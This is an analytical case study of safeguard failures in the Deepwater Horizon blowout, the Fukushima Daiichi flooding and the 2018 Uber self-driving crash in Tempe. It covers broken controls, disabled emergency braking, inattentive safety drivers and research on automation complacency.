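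Transocean denied that this was an oversight or a convenience. It told Fox News, in *Rig Worker Fire Alarm System on Gulf Rig Disabled Before Oil Spill*, that the bridge monitored hundreds of working detectors and that a person there sounded the general alarm when conditions required. It added that too many false alarms can themselves be dangerous. This is reasonable if the person on the bridge knows when to act, but the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) gives reason to doubt that. The crew broke the rig's own procedure by not sounding the general alarm after two detectors had gone off. An audit seven months earlier had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order, which undermines the claim that they all worked.

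The general alarm could not have stopped the blowout, and the people who died were awake and working. An earlier warning might still have led some of them to leave the area. Two of them were last seen in the room where the crew filtered drilling mud. After the first explosion, an officer on the bridge telephoned that room to warn the people there, but nobody answered.

The lack of any shutdown probably mattered more. Detectors in the engine rooms' air inlets set off an alarm on the bridge, but they did not stop the engines or close the inlets. The officers there had no training or procedure telling them when to do either, and nobody did. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. An automatic shutdown would have had its own risk, because the engines powered the electric thrusters that kept Deepwater Horizon above the well.

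The rig had six main engines in separate, fire-resistant rooms. This met the rules, which required the rig to keep its power if fire or flooding damaged any one compartment. But the rooms' air inlets were close enough together for one cloud of gas to reach all six rooms. The second explosion came from the direction of engine room 3 and blacked out the rig. All the fire pumps were electric, so the crew had no water to fight the fire. The Coast Guard recommended that such rigs also carry a pump that does not need electricity.

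### Two broken controls and a bent pipe

The crew controlled the blowout preventer through cables and a hydraulic line from the rig. The emergency disconnect system, which should have cut the drill pipe, sealed the well and released the rig, depended on the same cables and line. A few minutes after the explosions, the subsea supervisor pressed the system's button. The panel lit up as if the system were working, but he then saw that there was no hydraulic power and that the signal had not left the panel.

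The preventer had an automatic system, called the deadman, designed to act when the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. It would use batteries and pressurised fluid stored on the seabed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The explosions that disabled the disconnect system therefore probably triggered the deadman.

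Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each carry out the deadman sequence alone. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found bad wiring in both. In the blue pod, it had drained a 27-volt battery before the accident, leaving the pod useless. In the yellow pod, the valve that powered the shear ram had two magnetic coils, either of which could open it, but they were wired to pull against each other, so the valve would stay shut if both were on. Each coil was controlled by a separate computer with its own 9-volt battery, and one of those batteries was probably flat. If the CSB is right, the deadman worked because the flat battery kept one coil off, which allowed the other to open the valve.

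The shear ram still did not seal the well, because the drill pipe had bent to one side and part of it lay beyond the blades. The ram squeezed that part between its blunt surfaces and could not close fully. The CSB attributes the bend to "effective compression", a kind of buckling that engineers already knew from pipelines and well casings. When the crew closed the pipe ram, pressure built up inside the drill pipe, while the pressure outside it, above the ram, stayed much lower. No pipe is perfectly straight, and wherever it curves slightly, the wall is longer on the outside of the curve than on the inside. The pressure inside the pipe therefore pushes on a larger area on the outside of the curve and bends the pipe further, and if the pressure is high enough, the pipe buckles.

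On this account, the pipe ram, the only part of the preventer that had sealed the well, also made the shear ram fail. The shear ram punctured the pipe as it closed and let the oil flow again, minutes after the pipe ram had stopped it.

### Where the CSB differs from other investigators

Investigators agree that the pipe was off-centre but disagree on when and why it bent. Det Norske Veritas, which examined the preventer for the government, concluded that the rushing oil had buckled the pipe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pipe kept blowout preventer from stopping BP oil spill, report says* (2011). The CSB calculated that the flow alone was too weak to do this. *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* places the buckling in the first minutes of the blowout, not days later as others had assumed. Remotely operated vehicles triggered the shear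 ram on 22 April, so the ram could have first closed then.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had better evidence about the controls. Its *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) notes that every other major investigation except Transocean's had finished before the last tests on the preventer or lacked the full results. Those tests showed that a switch on the equipment used in the first round worked the opposite way from what the testers believed, so when they thought they had powered both coils of the miswired valve, they had powered only one. Earlier reports had therefore concluded that the valve could open with both coils powered, when it almost never did.

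The case for effective compression is weaker. Hart Energy's *CSB Applies New Term Explain Macondo Drillpipe Buckling* objected that the CSB had a model like everyone else but treated the rival explanations as mere theories. The objection has some force, because the CSB could not rule out that the drillpipe bent under the weight of the pipe above after the rig lost its grip. This was partly because BP and Cameron, which made the preventer, did not supply the performance data needed to check. But the CSB's explanation fits the recorded pressures and does not require a strong flow while the well was shut. It is also more worrying, because it implies that a crew could do everything promptly and still end up with a bent pipe across the blades.

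### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake cut every outside power line to the plant, so 12 of its 13 diesel generators started, as designed, and ran for about 50 minutes. The other generator was out of service for maintenance.

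The main wave of the tsunami then reached about 14 to 15 metres. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for 6.1 metres at most. The buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level, and the seawater pumps only 4 metres. The wave wrecked the pumps, which carried heat from the reactors to the sea and cooled most of the generators. Water poured into the basements that housed generators, batteries and switchgear (the equipment that distributes electricity around the plant), and 11 of the 12 generators stopped.

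The generator that kept working was one of Unit 6's. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps, and it stood in a separate building on ground about 13 metres above the sea. Unit 6's other two generators stopped when they lost their seawater cooling. The plant had two other air-cooled generators, which stayed dry but could not supply power because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. Having different types of generator helped only where the rest of the electrical path to the pumps had also escaped the water. The working Unit 6 generator supplied both Unit 5 and Unit 6, and their fuel did not melt.

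Units 1 and 2 lost their batteries as well as their generators, leaving operators without most of their instruments. Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps, but its valves were designed to close if the circuit that detected broken pipes lost power. The flood cut that power, so a precaution against broken pipes disabled the condenser. Operators could not reliably tell that it had stopped. Unit 3's batteries survived and kept some cooling going for more than a day. The fuel melted in all three reactors, and hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings.

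TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Daini, is about 12 kilometres to the south. The tsunami knocked out the seawater cooling at three of its four reactors, but one outside power line survived. The control rooms still had lights and readings, and operators could keep adding water to the reactors. About 200 workers laid some nine kilometres of temporary cable and replaced damaged motors, and all four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March. Daini shows how much a single working power line helped, though its main buildings also stood at 12 metres, above a wave that was about 9 metres over most of the site.

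### Whether anyone could have foreseen the wave

The original 1960s design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the one that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 in 2009. Also in 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers applied that warning to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. A senior executive, Sakae Muto, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method further. TEPCO did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

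An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in its 2012 report. It concluded that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the buildings could cut off all power, and that collusion between them had left the risk unaddressed. In its own report, published about two weeks earlier, in June, TEPCO had described the 2008 figure as a trial calculation that was not based on an accepted earthquake model. That October, a reform group inside the company conceded that TEPCO could have prepared better.

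In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put less weight on collusion and more on the widespread belief in Japan that a severe accident could not happen there. It noted that the 2008 estimate was close to the real wave and that TEPCO took no interim precautions while waiting for more research. The commission could not rule out that the earthquake had damaged safety equipment at Unit 1 before the water came, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had affected the main safety systems. In 2014, Japan's new nuclear regulator had also attributed Unit 1's loss of emergency power to the tsunami.

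Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether the tsunami was foreseeable. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but in 2025 a higher court overturned the order because it considered the 2002 warning too uncertain to require action. The Supreme Court rejected claims against the state in 2022 on different grounds. It found that a sea wall built to the 2008 calculation would probably have failed, because the real earthquake was much larger than the one in the calculation and its tsunami came from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that the government should also have required watertight buildings.

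The dissent is persuasive on this point. A flood at ground level would reach generators, batteries and switchgear together, and people could see that without predicting the wave's exact size or direction. Watertight doors, or one generator uphill with its own switchgear, would have helped against many different waves. The uncertainty in the 2008 figure was a poor reason to leave every source of emergency power exposed, even though it was a good reason to doubt a particular sea wall.

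### Destroyed safeguards and broken ones

Twelve of Fukushima Daiichi's generators started when the earthquake cut the outside power, so they would all have passed a routine test that morning. The flood then destroyed working equipment, and Deepwater Horizon's disconnect system failed for a similar reason. The remedy for such failures is to put safeguards in different places or make them withstand the same event. The battery in Deepwater Horizon's blue pod, by contrast, had run down before the explosions. A second pod in another place would not have helped if it had the same fault, and only a test or a monitor could have revealed the problem.

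The test must also check the parts separately. The deadman had four computers, two in each pod. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all four fail is

(1/10)⁴ = 1 in 10,000

If three are already dead, the chance that the system fails is 1 in 10. A test that checks only whether the ram closes gives the same result in both cases. The CSB found that before the accident, neither the rules nor industry guidance had required any test of the deadman. The tests introduced afterwards checked only whether the ram closed, so a preventer with the same faults could have passed them. Cameron's factory test would have caught the bad wiring because it checked each computer separately.

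Transocean's instructions for rebuilding the yellow pod's valve also included a check that would have found the crossed coils. The company thought its crew had probably rebuilt the valve on the rig, but could find no record of the check. People on the rig did know of another weakness in the shear ram, which could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe they used for most of the drilling at Macondo. They had worked out a two-step method that used a stronger set of blades first, but the deadman could not carry it out. This weakness did not cause the failure on 20 April, because the pipe in the preventer that day was 5½ inches.

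### Cost and schedule

There is strong evidence that cost pressure affected BP's decisions about the Macondo well, but only weak evidence that it affected the broken controls. BP had a programme called "every dollar counts", and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement found that 12 of 13 performance reviews of staff on the project measured cost savings. On the day of the blowout, a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run in the well. BP manager John Guide answered that they would never know "if your million dollar flush run was needed". BP had no policy for checking whether savings were making its operations less safe. In the weeks before the accident, its team made several choices that reduced costs and increased risk.

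Transocean based 60 per cent of the rig crew's bonuses on cost-related measures and 20 per cent on safety. The bureau thought this created conflicting priorities, but found no evidence that the company had directly rewarded anyone for delaying maintenance, or that longer offshore shifts, introduced partly to reduce the number of flights, had affected the crew's work. Nobody has shown that budget pressure led to the crossed wires. The missing test record suggests poor control of maintenance, which may or may not have had a financial cause.

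At Fukushima the pressure came mainly from fear of having to stop the reactors. An earthquake in 2007 had closed TEPCO's largest nuclear plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and pushed the company into its first annual loss in 28 years. In 2008 its engineers told Muto that a sea wall would take about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. TEPCO's reform group later wrote that managers had feared new safety measures would alarm the public, strengthen lawsuits against the company and lead to demands for a shutdown. Muto testified that he had asked for more study because the 15.7-metre figure was unreliable, not to save money. A Tokyo court acquitted him of professional negligence in 2019. The company's admission is better evidence of the general pressure than of Muto's own motive, but it helps explain why TEPCO did not add cheaper protection while the study went on.

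## How Uber's software and two braking systems failed in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was travelling north on Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Uber's operator, who was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, braked only after the impact.

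Nothing on the Uber car was broken, whereas on Deepwater Horizon and at Fukushima safeguards had broken or an outside event had destroyed them. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* found no faults or diagnostic messages. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's records to explain why it did not stop.

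### What the car recorded

Uber had equipped the car with eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Software combined the sensors' data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted where the object would go and planned the car's movements to avoid it. The table shows how the software interpreted the data on Herzberg.

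| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
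| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car slowed slightly towards the end because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

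### Why the software did not predict her path

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (where the sensors had already detected it) and a "goal", an assumption about what objects of that class usually do. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were already in the car's path.

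Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a person is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and a second later is 4.5 metres from it. She is approaching at 1.5 metres per second and will reach the path in

4.5 / 1.5 = 3 seconds

This calculation needs both positions. If the software reclassifies her between the two measurements and discards the first, it has only her second position, 4.5 metres to one side, and one position does not show that she is moving.

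Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had held the same classification just long enough to use a short history, and it still predicted that Herzberg would move along the left lane. The goal it had assigned to a vehicle or bicycle probably outweighed a fraction of a second of sideways movement.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Doing so would have helped, but the software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

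The NTSB explains that Uber's system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and lacked only the assumption that they might cross. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported instead that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk, and Streetsblog's *Uber’s Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) said much the same. One sentence in the NTSB's final report seems to support that account. But adding a category for pedestrians away from crosswalks would not have fixed the problem, because the system could already identify them. The software needed a more stable classification, or a way to predict movement without relying on classification.

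Herzberg was breaking Arizona law by crossing there, and the NTSB listed this among the factors in the crash. Such a crossing was also easy to foresee. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators for these encounters, but did not design its software to account for them.

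### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², which slows a car by about 16 mph every second, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Engineers call this rate of increase "jerk", and limiting it makes for a smoother ride.

In an emergency the software began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert when this began. At about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, the car covered

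19.2 × 1 = about 19 metres

during the delay. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the software applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber's design ruled out hard braking merely to make a crash less severe.

Early accounts of these rules differ from the NTSB's final report. The NTSB first reported that emergency braking was not enabled at all while the computer was driving, and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. IEEE Spectrum later wrote that the delay began with an alert, but according to the final report, the alert came only when the delay ended.

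Uber told investigators it had introduced the delay because false alarms from software still in development might make the car brake or swerve violently. This was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the figures do not show how many of these followed sudden braking. Like the staff who restricted the altitude warning at Guam, Uber's engineers gave up some protection to avoid nuisance alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might make technical sense, but criticised Uber for combining it with the rule against braking to soften a crash.

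Removing only one of these rules would have made little difference in Tempe. Without the delay, the software would have found at 1.2 seconds that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, so it would have sounded the alert earlier but slowed the car only gradually. Without the rule against softening a crash, hard braking would have started with 0.2 seconds left. Even if the brakes had reached 7 m/s² instantly, they would have reduced the speed by only

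7 × 0.2 = 1.4 metres per second, or about 3 mph

The jerk limit would have been a problem even if Uber had removed both rules. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. In that time it would have reduced the speed by

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, made a more hopeful estimate after the preliminary report put the start of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, he calculated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph, giving Herzberg a better chance of survival. That would have required an average deceleration of about 6.5 m/s² over the full 1.3 seconds, which Uber's jerk limit did not allow.

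### Why Volvo's own brakes were off

The XC90 came with a Volvo system called City Safety, which could warn the driver of a collision ahead and, through automatic emergency braking (AEB), brake by itself when it detected an imminent one. The system could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked normally when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's software took control.

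Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB). Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from Uber's software and Volvo's AEB. Federal standards did not require AEB, so switching it off did not violate them.

Both problems were real. Radar interference could have impaired both systems at once, so leaving Volvo's on would not have guaranteed an independent safeguard. But the two companies solved both problems within nine months of the crash, and Uber could have waited for a solution before testing at up to 45 mph at night. The NTSB objected that Uber had removed Volvo's system without fully replacing its abilities, such as emergency braking to soften an unavoidable collision.

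### What Volvo's simulation can show

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded if it had been on. Its engineers used video of the crash to create 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming each time that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the simulations, City Safety detected her as a hazard from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds.

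Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not need to stop completely. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation shows that City Safety could have braked in time if it had detected Herzberg properly, but not how reliably it would have done so at night. Volvo had chosen a range of plausible movements, not a random sample, and had assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the 85 per cent figure is not her chance of escaping. In the recordings from Uber's forward-facing cameras, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, half a second after the simulated warning. Volvo's camera was different, however, and 2 seconds would still have left time for the automatic braking.

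The crash was also near the limits of City Safety's capabilities. Its stated range for pedestrians went up to 43 mph, and the car was moving slightly faster when the simulated braking began. The system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph, but slowing from 43 mph to below 10 mph requires a reduction of more than 33 mph. The results for the three remaining collisions may therefore be optimistic.

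Physical tests are better evidence because they use real sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same car model at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment, and the car avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. That supports Volvo's general claim, but the car in Tempe was travelling faster. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, told Claims Journal (2018) that Herzberg might have survived if Volvo's system had been able to intervene.

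Results on ordinary roads are more modest. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no fewer at night on roads without streetlights. Mill Avenue had streetlights, and Streetsblog (2022) reports a 33 per cent reduction on well-lit roads after dark. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, using data from carmakers and the US government, found a reduction of only 9 per cent in a category of frontal crashes that included pedestrians and cyclists. In night tests by the American Automobile Association, cars avoided none of the pedestrian collisions in 2019 but 60 per cent in 2025, according to Carey's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection Effective Rates Rising*.

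These averages cover many models and kinds of crash, so they cannot give the odds for this one. Thatcham's test is a closer match. It suggests that City Safety would probably have at least slowed the car substantially, but it is less certain that the system would have saved Herzberg's life.

### Uber's changes and its own simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a maximum speed of 25 mph. By then it had changed its software and how it used Volvo's system.

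| Feature | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking history after reclassification | Discarded | Kept |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk | No goal of crossing | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Response to an emergency | One-second delay | No deliberate delay |
| Unavoidable collision | Alert and gradual slowing | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
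| Volvo's collision warning and AEB | Off while Uber's software drove | On |

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. It also raised the limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, so deceleration could reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

Uber shortened the delay in stages before removing it, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. This suggests that the delay was less necessary than Uber's engineers had thought. However, the cars were now driving at no more than 25 mph, so the result does not show how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash.

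At the investigators' request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

Such early detection would have made emergency braking unnecessary. According to the NTSB, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds to go. To stop from 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) in that distance, it needed average braking of

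20² / (2 × 74) = about 2.7 m/s²

The old software could have braked that hard without triggering the delay. The failure to predict Herzberg's path therefore mattered more than the emergency rules, which applied only once the car was very close to her.

Uber's simulation is weaker evidence about the new software in general. The company ran it after months of studying this crash, and the new version included other changes. The result therefore cannot show which change made the difference, or how the software would have handled a pedestrian who moved or looked different.

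### Depending on one perception system

Uber's car had redundant and diverse sensors. Lidar, radar and cameras work on different principles, so a condition such as darkness was unlikely to defeat all three. But they all supplied the same software, which had to classify each object and predict its path before the car would respond. Ordinary steering and braking, emergency braking and the alert to the operator all depended on that prediction, and all came too late because the prediction did. A fourth kind of sensor supplying the same software might have made no difference.

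Volvo's AEB was the only automatic braking on the car that did not depend on Uber's classifications. It had its own radar, camera and rules for when to brake, but it used the same brakes and its camera had to work in the same darkness, so it was not completely independent. It could still have steadily tracked a person whom Uber's software kept reclassifying. The NTSB argued in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, a response to US regulators, that even a mature automated car can come close to crashing, and that whether it avoids the crash will depend partly on the underlying collision-avoidance technology.

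Consumer Reports' *‘Outrageous safety lapses’ by Uber preceded fatal self-driving car crash* argued that the system was too dangerous to test anywhere but on a closed track. The NTSB instead expected a system in development to make mistakes, and judged the risk by Uber's other safeguards. That test is more useful, because a closed track cannot reproduce everything people do on a city street, but Uber's safeguards failed it too. With Volvo's system off, the operator was the only safeguard that did not depend on Uber's software to recognise the danger. Uber relied on her to notice an emergency and take over during the one-second delay, but designed the car to alert her only after the delay was over.

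## Why Uber's safety driver was not a working safeguard

Uber expected its software to make mistakes, and the operator was the human fallback. She was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed the route 73 times with the computer driving. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. People still disagree about how much this was misconduct and how much it was a predictable result of the job Uber had given her.

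### What people do badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers create such jobs. They automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching for the automation to fail. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an audible automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

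Taking over is also hard for someone who has only been watching. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Uber's one-second delay in emergency braking did nearly the opposite by leaving the response to the operator.

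Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, and a city street gives people more to look at than a control panel does, so her half-hour figure is only a rough guide for drivers. Even so, Uber allowed its operators to drive for up to four and a half hours before they had to take a break.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch an automated monitor's failures. In four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation, forty people did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while a computer watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The computer's success rate stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant success rate were catching substantially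 fewer of the missed malfunctions than the others were.

An earlier report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes a similar test on 24 adults in more detail. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and the computer dealt with 14 of them at its high setting and 9 at its low one. People whose computer alternated between the settings were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose computer stayed at one setting continued to catch far fewer. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people used to a constant setting improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

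These results only partly explain what happened in Tempe. Participants in the 1992 test were told to concentrate on their other two tasks, and in the 1993 study people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Uber's operator had only a small official task besides monitoring, but she was also using her phone, which was a much larger one. The NTSB also argued, citing other research, that operators are more likely to become complacent as automation improves. In the 1992 test, though, a constant low success rate was as harmful to monitoring as a constant high one. But even at the high setting the computer failed about once every five minutes, so the test cannot show what happens when failures are rare.

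Simulator studies of partly automated cars have also found that drivers detect fewer hazards as a drive goes on. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in his draft testimony to the US Senate, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), that drivers are poor at monitoring automation and often disengage from the driving task.

### What the operator did

Before the drive, a camera facing the driver's seat recorded the operator taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of view. Her account with a video service streamed a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. She looked down towards the console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, or 34 per cent of that time. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during her first loop of the route.

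In the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The final look began about six seconds before impact. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using Uber's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The evidence that she was watching a programme on her phone is strong but indirect, because the camera footage does not show the phone's screen.

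About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the driver that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Her last use of the tablet came after this warning. One prompt response proves little about her general alertness, but it fits Bainbridge's argument that people need an alarm. In the moments before the collision, the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds were left.

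The safety driver had a clear line of sight to Elaine Herzberg for the full 5.6 seconds between the sensors first detecting Herzberg and the impact. But the car was at first coming out of a long curve beneath an overpass, where drivers usually look along their own lane, so the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg at once. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact. Allowing for both possibilities, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

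That estimate looks cautious. Investigators appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, although a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s². From 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, it would have stopped in

19.7² / (2 × 9) = about 22 metres

At full speed the car covered its braking distance in 1.1 seconds, so a driver had to be braking fully at least 1.1 seconds before the impact to stop in time. That gave the driver 2.8 seconds from the start of the straight to react and reach full braking. The operator looked up about 1 second before the impact, too late to stop even if she had reacted instantly.

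Visibility at night was probably good enough for a driver to see Herzberg. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so an ordinary driver would have done worse. But 637 feet is nearly twice the distance at which the car's sensors had first detected Herzberg.

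### What Uber decided

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one behind the wheel and one recording events on a laptop. Uber then fitted the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that this change let it put more test cars on the road. The operator in the Tempe crash had begun her training in the second seat and switched to working alone that October.

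The second person's official job was to record events, but that person could also notice hazards, remind the driver to watch the road and see if the driver was using a phone. Two people on the same quiet drive are not fully independent safeguards, because both might come to trust the car, but the driver would have found it much harder to watch television for 40 minutes beside a colleague.

Uber's other check on operators was the camera facing the driver's seat. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules called for dismissal. Uber therefore knew that operators were breaking the ban, but its checks were too rare to establish how common this was.

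The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber encouraged operators to report one another's violations, but after it removed the second person, nobody else was in the car to report the driver. That decision weakened three safeguards: the second observer, the reminder to the driver and the reports that prompted supervisors to check the recordings.

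Regular checks would have been practical. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Suppose that the supervisors had watched ten minutes of each operator's driving every week:

254 × 10 = 2,540 minutes, or about 42 hours

That comes to less than three hours per supervisor. If the operator's last trip was typical of her driving, a ten-minute sample would have shown her looking down for more than three minutes.

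The Uber division that ran the tests employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess risk. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for assessing risk. The division did not follow its drug-testing policy consistently. It never tested this operator, even when her supervisor came to the scene after the crash. A police officer trained to recognise impairment examined her and found no grounds for a test, so drugs do not appear to have played a part. The NTSB treated Uber's failure to test her as evidence of how it enforced its rules in general.

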